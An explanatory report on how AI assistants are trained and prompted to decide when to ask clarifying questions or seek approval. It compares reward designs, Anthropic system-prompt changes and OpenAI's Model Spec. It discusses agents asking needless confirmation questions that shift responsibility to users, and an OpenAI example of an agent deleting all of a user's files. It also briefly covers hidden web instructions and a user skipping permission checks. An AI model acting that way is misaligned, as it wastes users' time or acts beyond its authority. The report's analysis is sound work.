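The table shows results in rooms that the robot had not seen in training.

| When the robot could ask | Success | Questions per task |
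|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.3% | 0 |
| At the start, choosing questions at random | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| At the start, after training | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Every five steps, after training | 33.6% | 0.71 |
| Every step, after training with a price of 0.002 | 34.7% | 21.39 |

The robot that could ask only at the start gained 14.4 points of success from 0.37 questions per task, far more than enough to offset the penalty for asking. Letting it ask later added 0.34 questions per task but only 0.9 points, or about 2.6 points per extra question. That is roughly half of what would offset the penalty, so unless the later questions also saved steps, training had only approximated the best policy.

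In the last row, the researchers cut the penalty for each question to 0.002 and let the robot ask at every step. It asked about 21 more questions per task, and its success rate rose by 1.1 points. Hardly anyone would answer that many questions to have a robot open a microwave. The researchers changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

A fixed penalty per question can also teach a model to avoid questions that users can't answer, since these carry the same penalty as other questions but bring no benefit. When the program ignored half of the questions about location, the share of the robot's questions that were about location fell from 65% to 47%, while the share about direction rose from 21% to 38%.

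A fixed penalty has the weakness of applying equally to needed and needless questions. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, where they tested three sizes of penalty on language-model agents for each action that involved the user. The penalties could reduce the demands on the user, but they could also reduce success. The researchers think one reason is that the reward signal was too sparse to show the agent which of its actions had helped.

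### Charging for demands in a row

Yao and colleagues therefore dropped the price per action and trained their agents in two stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote example conversations in which an agent keeps track of what it has learned, revises wrong assumptions, plans around the remaining turns and avoids vague or repeated requests. The researchers fine-tuned their models on these examples.
2. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever two consecutive actions both involved the user. A second penalty applied to failed runs that ended early because the agent had spent its allowance of text on reasoning.

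An agent can easily avoid the first penalty by opening a file between two questions, though it still interrupts the user twice. An agent that asks two questions in succession is penalized even if both are needed.

The penalty also seems to apply mainly to confirmation questions rather than clarifying ones. The paper's example of an action that involves the user is checking an answer with them. In one of its three tasks, the agent asks questions to uncover the hidden twist in a story, but the paper describes these as queries to the environment. Yao and colleagues report that the method achieved higher success with less user effort than other reinforcement learning methods, but this doesn't show that the agents asked fewer needless clarifying questions.

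### Charging for the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, charge for a question according to how hard it is to answer. Their method, PPP, trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B on two kinds of task: finding the functions in a program that a bug report requires someone to change, and answering research questions by searching documents. A language model rewrites each complete request as a vague one. The simulated user has the complete request and one of 20 preferences, such as wanting short questions, all the questions at once or none at all. The total reward is

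$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{questions}} + R_{\text{preference}}.$$

The simulated user classifies each question when it replies:

| How the simulated user replies | Effort | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the complete request | Low | None, and 0.05 extra if all the agent's questions are like this |
| Cannot or will not answer | Medium | −0.1 |
| Answers with information from outside the complete request | High | −0.5 |

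The preference reward adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference and subtracts points if it doesn't. The agent loses 1 point if it asks any questions when the user dislikes them. If the user wants at least three questions, the agent loses 1 point for each question short of three.

A question that fills a real gap therefore carries no penalty. If complete success earns a reward of 1, a question the user can't answer is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points, and a question that sends the user to read documentation only if the increase is at least 50.

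The training formula weakens these penalties because it limits each run's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing runs. An agent that fails the task completely and asks three questions the user can't answer has a total of −0.3, which the formula raises to 0, the same score as if it had failed without asking. The penalties therefore matter mainly in runs that at least partly succeed.

The table shows results on vague requests, averaged over the 20 preferences. The task score for bug reports is an F1 score, calculated like Ask-F1. "Low effort" is the share of sessions in which the user had only low-effort questions to answer. It excludes sessions in which the agent got a vague request wrong without asking anything.

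| Model | Bug reports: task score | Bug reports: low effort | Research: correct | Research: low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5% | 39.6% |
| Task and preference rewards | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0% | 44.8% |
| All three rewards (PPP) | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6% | 22.5% | 43.2% |

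On bug reports, PPP greatly reduced the effort of answering, and its task score was almost the same as with the task reward alone. On research questions it made less difference. The number of questions on bug reports rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 per session, mostly because the agent asked more questions that were easy to answer. Without the penalty, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or found hard to answer.

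These figures depend on which model judges the effort. Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five OpenAI models as the simulated user, and the low-effort share on bug reports ranged from 74.9% to 89.5%.

### Scoring the questions as a set

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask all its questions in one message, before a separate agent starts fixing the software. A judge model scores each set of questions in four stages:

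1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the shortened bug report doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share that are not similar to one another or to questions about other reports.
3. *Answerability* is the share that the complete report answers.
4. *Relevance* is the average weight of the kinds of information requested. The weights come from an experiment that hid different kinds of information from an agent and estimated how much each mattered to its success. They range from 0.34 for details of the error to 0.065 for external references.

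The reward is the average of the four scores. A set that fails a stage gets no reward and skips the remaining stages. The pass mark for the first two stages is 0.5.

The number of questions doesn't appear in this reward, since every score is a share or an average. If the model asks only about the error message and the question passes every stage, it scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34) ÷ 4 = 0.835. If it also asks about the software version and how to reproduce the bug, and those questions pass every stage too, the average weight falls to 0.215 and the score to 0.804. The reward therefore discourages any question that is less relevant than the others, even if the model needs the answer.

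In practice, the model didn't go to that extreme. It asked 1.5 questions per report before reinforcement learning and 3.0 afterwards. The table shows results on 250 shortened reports.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| The model before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| The model trained without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
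| The fully trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The trained model fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5 (a difference of three reports) while asking 41% fewer questions. But the judge found nearly two-thirds of each model's questions redundant or unanswerable, so a user would still see about 1.9 needless questions per report from the trained model, compared with about 3.2 from GPT-5.

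The answerability score is also a poor guide to whether the questions help. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored slightly higher than it did afterward, yet its questions hardly helped the agent. Removing the answerability stage lowered the score by only about 3 points but the share of bugs fixed by 12.

The relevance weights are uncertain too. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the ranking as indicative. They justify the weights partly by arguing that the information people leave out most often matters less than what they leave out more rarely. But the share of the vaguest reports that lack details of the error is 33% in their text and 65% in their table. The higher figure would make this the most common gap as well as the most damaging.

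### Crediting the information in the reply

CIGAsk, the method of Li, Wu and Meng, combines the bonus, the charge and the credit for useful replies described in the previous section. For the credit, a copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

$$\text{credit} = 0.3 \times \left[\log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{no reply})\right].$$

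If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the credit is 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33. If the reply changes nothing, the credit is 0. Scoring with an unchanging copy of the model seems to matter. When the model in training did the scoring itself, as in InfoPO, it asked for clarification on only 23% of unclear questions.

The researchers removed each part of the reward in turn. The needless share is calculated from the ask rates, given that 16% of the questions are unclear.

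| Reward, in addition to the score for the answer | Answer score | Asked on unclear questions | Asked on clear questions | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, bonus and charge | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61% |
| Bonus and charge only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 53% |
| Credit only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 53% |
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68% |

Adding the credit to the bonus and charge improved the answers but also raised the false-ask rate by 9 points. In every version, more than half of the questions were needless.

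Li, Wu and Meng also varied the size of the bonus and penalty, setting both to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The model asked for clarification less often at 0.1 and 0.5 than at 0.3, on both clear and unclear questions. But because the two always changed together, the penalty never grew relative to the bonus. Raising only the penalty for asking on a clear question would have been a better test of whether it controls over-asking.

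The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same rewards, Google's Gemma 2 9B asked on 81.3% of unclear questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of its questions were needless. For Zephyr 7B, the figures were 71.2% and 4.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance, but a penalty that works for one model may not work for another.

### Learning from experts when to stop

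Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, avoid simulated users. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses 2,000 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients, and treats what the pharmacist went on to do as a guide to what the model should do. It works in three steps:

1. At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the important information that the pharmacist still obtained.
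2. If the list is empty, the right decision is to stop. Otherwise, it is to ask.
3. The model in training decides whether to stop and writes a question, and the method scores both.

Apart from an adjustment for format and length, the reward is

$$R = D \times (1 + \beta Q).$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the decision to ask or stop is right and 0 if it's wrong. $Q$ is 1 for a question that targets something on the list, 0.5 for a relevant but imprecise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. The developer sets $\beta$, which controls how much a good question is rewarded. Because $D$ multiplies everything, a good question gets no reward if the pharmacist had already finished.

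If $q$ is the chance that something important is still missing, asking earns $q(1 + \beta Q)$ on average and stopping earns $1 - q$. The model should ask when

$$q > \frac{1}{2 + \beta Q}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a precise question is worth asking when $q$ is above one-third. The threshold for an irrelevant question is one-half, so the reward still favors asking one when the model is 60% sure something is missing but has no idea what.

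Wei and colleagues leave generic items off the list. For example, pharmacists often ask whether a patient is pregnant before choosing a medicine, but if that question were on the list, the model could learn to ask everyone.

They trained Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model became more than three times as good at asking precisely targeted questions, and it ended conversations correctly over 92% of the time. The 92% figure doesn't show how often the model ended conversations too early.

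Wei and colleagues also deployed a trained model in a large online medical service, where they say its success rate exceeded that of human experts. The evaluation was their own, and their descriptions of it differ. The 2026 conference version of *Grounded in Reality* says in its abstract that the model surpassed "an internal expert baseline" in a professional audit, but its summary for general readers says the model outperformed "an existing expert system". Neither description shows whether patients found the model's questions worth answering.

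### Tests on clear requests and with people

The table shows which researchers tested their models on clear requests and with real people.

| Method | Clear requests | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Miller and colleagues | Yes, with students that lacked nothing | Paid workers talked to the program, but not to test the price |
| *DialFRED* | No separate result | Paid workers wrote questions and answers, and a program answered in the tests |
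| Yao and colleagues | No, the tasks involve finding something hidden | No |
| Sun and colleagues (PPP) | Yes | No |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | No | No |
| Li, Wu and Meng (CIGAsk) | Yes | No |
| Wei and colleagues (Learn-to-Ask) | Only turns where the pharmacist had finished | Yes, in the online service |

Sun and colleagues report that their trained agent asked often on vague requests (100% of bug reports and 85% of research questions) and seldom on complete ones. That is a good sign, because 12 of every 13 training requests were vague, which could easily have taught it to ask about everything. After training, the agent fixed slightly fewer of 100 software issues when their descriptions were complete (about 53%, down from 55.8%), but more when the same issues were described vaguely (36%, up from 29%).

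Li, Wu and Meng also tried their Qwen model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. These aren't exact false-ask rates, because some of the questions were unclear. One was about who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", and the model reasonably asked which year the user meant.

### What the charges miss

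The next table compares four of the rewards when an assistant asks exactly one question. The first three columns of figures are for a request that lacks something the assistant needs. The rows for PPP and CIGAsk show what the question adds to the task reward, and the last row shows the whole Learn-to-Ask reward with $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Needed question | Question the request already answers | Question the user can't answer | Any question when nothing is missing |
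|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DialFRED* | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 or −0.1 |
| PPP | 0 or +0.05 | 0 or +0.05 | −0.1 | 0 or +0.05 if the request contains the answer |
| CIGAsk | +0.3, and up to 0.6 for the reply | +0.3 | About +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 |

*DialFRED* penalises a needed question as much as one the user has already answered. PPP doesn't penalise questions the user has already answered, because it counts any question as low effort if the complete request answers it. CIGAsk and Learn-to-Ask penalise asking at the wrong time but still reward a useless question when information is missing. *Asking What Matters* gives no reward for a redundant question if it is the only one asked, but this depends on a judge recognising that the question is redundant.

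The other three recent rewards in the table also depend on a judgment of each question or request. CIGAsk needs a label marking each training request as clear or unclear, and a simulated user that answers properly. When a weaker model played the user, its reply was consistent with the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases checked. The trained model then asked on 46% of unclear questions instead of 87%, because it had learned from the bad answers that asking was seldom worthwhile.

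A fixed penalty needs no judge, but somebody has to choose its size, and none of these researchers based theirs on how much real users mind being asked. *DialFRED* penalizes 20 questions as much as failing the task. If a failure takes the user 20 minutes to fix, that treats each question as a minute of the user's time, but if it takes two hours, each question counts as six minutes. The penalty would need to change with the task to match the user's actual loss.

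The penalty also depends on what counts as one question. *DialFRED* penalizes each question, while Yao and colleagues penalize consecutive demands. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training for a counselling assistant included a penalty for asking two or more distinct questions in one message, on the grounds that this pressures the person to deal with several threads at once. That may suit counselling, but it would penalize an agent for sending a busy user all its questions together.

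*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) makes the penalty for asking adjustable. It varies the penalties during training and includes them in the model's input, so a developer can set a high penalty for a user in a meeting and a low one for a user at the keyboard without retraining the model. According to figures quoted by Li, Wu and Meng, its model asked on 43% of unclear questions and 21% of clear ones in a test with equal numbers of each, so about a third of its questions were still needless.

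## Acting, looking it up or asking permission in deployed assistants

A developer can write an instruction that changes how often an assistant asks questions, without retraining the model. This instruction usually goes in the *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the user's first message. Users can add their own instructions, and programmers often keep theirs in a file that the agent reads whenever it works on a project.

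An instruction takes effect immediately and can change how many questions a model asks, as LHAW showed with a note about a busy user. But the same instruction applies to someone looking up a pharmacy's opening hours and someone planning a week of programming, unless the developer writes separate versions.

### The rule Anthropic added in April 2026

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the prompts that Anthropic wrote for two successive models in its chat website and apps. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, came with a new section on acting and clarifying. The full text in Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains three rules:

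1. If a request leaves out only minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt straight away. It should ask first only if it cannot answer without the missing information, for example when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.
2. If a tool could supply the information, Claude should use it before asking. It might search, check a calendar or look up the user's location.
3. Once Claude has started, it should finish. It should search again if the first search misses, deal with every part of the request, and read the results itself instead of leaving the user to go through them.

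In ordinary chat, this mostly agrees with the calculation of what a question is worth, because the user can correct a wrong draft in one message. It works less well when Claude acts on the world. If Claude is booking the table at Marino's and the calendar doesn't show how many guests are coming, the number is more than a minor detail, but Claude could still carry out the request by booking for two. The section has no separate rule for requests that fall between missing a minor detail and being impossible to carry out. Read literally, the word "only" means that Claude should guess.

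The same prompt instructs Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response, and to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Claude should also search for a suitable tool before telling users that it can't see their calendar or files.

### What the later prompts keep

The section did not last long in the published prompts. It is missing from the Opus 4.8 prompt, which Anthropic published on 28 May, and from the June prompt for Claude Fable 5, a model in the tier above Opus. It is also missing from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an Indonesian and a German page that reproduce the prompts in English. The section first appeared in the prompt for Opus 4.7, but the November entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) no longer includes it.

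| Prompt | Section on acting and clarifying | Rule to use a tool before asking | Limit of one question per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June | No | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | No | No | No |
| Opus 5, 9 November | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November | No | Yes | Yes |

All six prompts keep the sentence about trying to address an ambiguous query before asking, but none of the later ones include the instruction to ask first only when a request is unanswerable. The table leaves out the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

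Anthropic has written some narrow rules instead of a general one. Since 30 October, the Opus 5 prompt has covered over-the-counter medicine for children. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude must ask for both, because a small dosing error can harm an infant. It then looks up the product's label if it can search the web. Under a rule in the November prompt, when someone wants help deciding how to vote and hasn't mentioned their priorities, Claude first gives a short, neutral account of the options and then asks what matters most to them. Claude should avoid asking people who may be in a mental health crisis questions that assess their safety. These rules reflect what is at stake in each subject better than a single rule could, but they cover only the subjects Anthropic thought of.

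The published prompts are also an incomplete guide to what Claude receives. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic's index to these pages, the company publishes one version of each current model's prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A rule about using tools might well remain in the versions for chats with search. None of these prompts applies to products that developers build on Claude. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work.

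Developers can also use tool descriptions to tell a model when to ask questions. In April, Willison got Claude to list its tools and found one named "ask_user_input_v0". Anthropic's published prompts don't include the tool's description.

Anthropic may have dropped the section because newer models no longer needed it, because the section caused too many needless guesses, or because Anthropic moved the text to an unpublished part of the prompt. jsynowiec observes in *Evolution of Claude System Prompts* that Anthropic's more elaborate instructions, including this one, consistently appear in Opus prompts first. That pattern would fit an experiment that Anthropic later ended, but it is not evidence of why Anthropic dropped the section.

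### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

According to Willison, Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so OpenAI's written policy is visible mainly in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The default behaviours listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* include "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Under a later version, summarised in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, the model should both state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

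The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October also covers agents. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to calculating the value of a question, but OpenAI leaves the model to decide what "appropriate" means. Anthropic's April rule was easier to follow, but following it could more easily lead to a mistake.

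Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to OpenAI's approach because it also relies on the model's judgement. Under such principles, a model's behaviour depends a lot on its training. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than any other model in LHAW, although OpenAI's guidance doesn't encourage questions any more than Anthropic's does.

### Users who want an interview first

Some users objected to the April rule because they want more questions. In a discussion of Willison's article, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, on the programming forum Hacker News, a user called embedding-shape had tried similar instructions and found the results "never good". Another, gck1, makes the model interview him before every piece of work and save the answers in a file that takes precedence over the rest of the plan. Without the file, he says, his intent gets lost in the chat transcript.

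Others said that when the agent started too soon, they had to tell it to undo work, or it made decisions that harmed the project. One said that early questions sometimes show him the whole idea is wrong, which he would much rather learn before reviewing a large amount of output. Another complained that when he asks what would happen if he made some change, Claude Code makes the change. But a third sometimes phrases instructions as leading questions and wants Claude to act on them, so neither always answering such questions nor always acting on them would suit both users.

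These comments come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how many users agree. Several concern Claude Code, which the published chat prompt doesn't govern. One commenter blamed the section for his long struggle to make Claude ask questions, but the section had been public for only a few days. Another thought Opus 4.7 was already good at asking clarifying questions in Claude Code and guessed that Anthropic had added the section to stop it from asking too many in chat.

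Still, the objection makes sense for long tasks, though it may not for short ones. In an invented example, an agent has a 30% chance of building the wrong thing, and reviewing and undoing the work would take its user an hour. If the agent first interviews the user for five minutes, the chance falls to 10%. The user loses 18 minutes on average without the interview and 11 minutes with it, five for the interview and six for the remaining mistakes. If the task is a chat reply that takes two minutes to correct, the same interview raises the average loss from 36 seconds to more than five minutes.

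The value of a question, as defined earlier, counts only what the assistant learns, but commenters also valued interviews for what the user learns. One said the questions show how the model is "thinking" about the work, so that he can correct it. A short written plan could show him the same thing without requiring an answer to each point, though he would have to read it closely enough to notice what is wrong.

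A compulsory interview also produces needless questions when a request is already clear. gck1's other method has a second agent ask the questions instead of putting them to the user. The main agent has to explain its goals and plan to this agent, which can't read any files and can only ask questions. He reports that this usually produces a well-balanced plan. The second agent can expose gaps in the reasoning, but it can't supply a preference that only the user knows, so the main agent must still ask the user some questions.

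The commenters had opposite theories about Anthropic's motives. Some suspected that the company earns more from wrong attempts, since customers pay for the text a model processes. Another said that clarifying uses more text too. Someone else suggested that a session the user abandons after a good early question looks like a failure in usage statistics. A measure of success that counted such sessions as failures would be flawed, but the thread offers no evidence that Anthropic uses one.

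### Questions that pass responsibility to the user

Asking questions can improve the work when the user knows something the assistant doesn't, but some questions only shift responsibility to the user. Suppose a user writes, "Rename these photos by date and upload them to the shared album." The assistant renames them and asks, "Shall I upload them now?" The user has already answered that. Or suppose the user wants the photos to load faster on a website, and the assistant asks whether to use lossy or lossless compression. The answer will change the files, but a user who doesn't know the terms can only guess. If the photos then look poor, the user appears to have chosen the method.

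PersonaCUABench offers some evidence that agents do this, since they sometimes asked questions after the simulated user had told them to go ahead. Anthropic's rule about finishing a task and another passage in the April prompt address a similar habit. When a user says "Add this to my Todoist" (a to-do list app), writing out an entry for the user to copy doesn't complete the task. Claude should first look for a way to add it, and offer the text only if there isn't one.

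Why an assistant might learn to pass responsibility back to the user is conjecture, because the training experiments described earlier did not test for it. One possibility is that developers penalise wrong actions much more heavily than questions. If an agent loses 10 points for a wrong upload and 0.1 for asking, and 2% of its uploads would be wrong, acting loses 0.2 points on average, so the agent scores best by asking every time. Asking may still waste more of the user's time. If a wrong upload takes five minutes to undo and a reply takes one, acting wastes six seconds on average and asking wastes a minute.

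Training an agent to be careful before dangerous steps might also make it hesitate before harmless ones, particularly if a simulated user approves everything instantly. The habit could also come from text written by people, since shop staff and contractors often ask "Shall I go ahead?", sometimes so that the customer shares the blame. A developer could test the first explanation by training copies of the same model with different penalties for confirmation questions and counting how often each asks about steps the user has already requested.

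### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents also stop to ask permission to run commands or change files. The software around the model often makes these requests and blocks the command until the user approves.

Some users turn permission requests off. One of the Hacker News commenters runs Claude with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option when other agents call it. He says this works for fairly complex tasks, but he doesn't say whether he chose it because the requests had become tiresome.

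People who leave permission requests on may come to approve them without reading. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of this, because most requests are harmless and even a careful user would approve them. If an agent makes 100 requests and the user should refuse three, one among the first 20 and two later, a careful user would approve 97% and a user who stopped reading after the first 20 would approve 99%.

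| User | Requests approved | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 97% | 3 of 3 |
| Stops reading after the first 20 | 99% | 1 of 3 |
| Never reads them | 100% | 0 of 3 |

Two users can have nearly the same approval rate even if one catches every bad request and the other catches none. To detect a habit of approving without checking, a developer would have to include some requests that users should refuse, both early and late in their use of the agent, and compare how many they catch. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment let many faulty replies through, so approval may not catch most mistakes. But that experiment tested recommendations, not commands, and did not test the effect of repeated requests.

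If needless requests do wear down users' attention, they also make the important requests less useful. Suppose a deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying 10,000 minutes of work. A user who would notice the mistake 80% of the time saves 8 minutes on average by checking. If earlier needless requests have cut that chance to 10%, checking saves only 1 minute on average, which may be no more than the check takes.

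An agent shouldn't need permission for harmless lookups. In the Opus 4.7 and 4.8 prompts that have a section on finding tools, Anthropic tells Claude it doesn't need permission to search for them.

### Approval worth asking for

An agent is justified in asking for confirmation before a step that would cost more than the user has agreed to, that it cannot undo, or that the user has not authorised. The first two cases fit the usual calculation, since even a rare mistake can do enough harm to outweigh a minute's delay.

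Whether an agent needs permission does not depend on how confident it is. An agent asked to find out why a colleague's report is late might be almost certain that the user wouldn't mind it opening the colleague's mailbox, but it still needs permission, and the user may not be the person who can give it. A request does authorise the ordinary steps it requires, so an agent asked to upload files doesn't need to ask "Shall I upload them now?"

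An agent should also check where an instruction came from. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that an assistant may mistakenly follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. If text on a web page instructs the agent to make a payment that the user never mentioned, that text can't count as the user's approval.

Rules like these work only if the model recognises the limits of its authority and stays within them. Software that blocks an action until the user approves it offers protection even when the model misjudges those limits.

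A request for permission should describe the step and point out the most likely mistake, as in "This will permanently delete 1,140 customer records, including 12 with open orders. Delete them?" A bare "May I continue?" gives the user nothing to check. The agent should ask just before the deletion, when the numbers are available.

### A procedure and four requests

An assistant can combine these rules in four steps. The first three deal with missing information, and the last applies whether or not any is missing.

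1. *Look it up.* If an obvious search might supply what is missing, try that first.
2. *Act and state the assumption.* If something is still missing but the user could easily notice and correct a wrong guess, choose the likeliest reading and mention it at the start of the reply.
3. *Ask once.* If a wrong guess would be expensive and the user can answer, put every question that matters into one message. If the user can't answer, choose an option that the assistant can undo.
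4. *Seek approval.* Before a step that goes beyond the agreed cost, can't be undone or lies outside the request, describe the exact step and wait.

The following requests are invented.

| Request | What the assistant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Send Priya the slides from Tuesday's meeting." | The calendar lists one Priya at the meeting, and its entry links to one set of slides. | Look it up, then send them. |
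| "Turn these notes into a one-page summary." | The notes don't show who the summary is for. | Write it for colleagues who missed the meeting, and say so in the first line. |
| "Order 80 printed invitations for our anniversary party. Spend up to £200." | The calendar has provisional bookings on 12 and 19 June. | Ask once: "Should the invitations show 12 or 19 June?" |
| "Clear out the old customer records." | Company policy defines "old" as seven years, and the database has no backup. | Look up the policy, make a backup if possible, and seek approval before any permanent deletion. |

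If a user asks an assistant to send slides to Priya, it is needless for the assistant to ask "Shall I send the slides?" But if the calendar lists two people called Priya, the assistant has to ask which one, because it can't take back a file sent to the wrong person.

The invitations example shows the gap in Anthropic's April rule. An assistant could print either date, so the request isn't strictly unanswerable, but a wrong guess could waste up to £200. Once the user chooses a date, the assistant can place the order without further approval if the price is within the limit.

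In the customer records case, the assistant knows what "old" means but still has to stop before deleting, because it can't reverse the deletion. If it can move the records to an archive from which anyone could restore them, it should do that, report it, and ask once about permanent deletion. Asking for approval of each record would add 1,139 needless questions and make the user more likely to approve deleting the 12 records with open orders without reading them.
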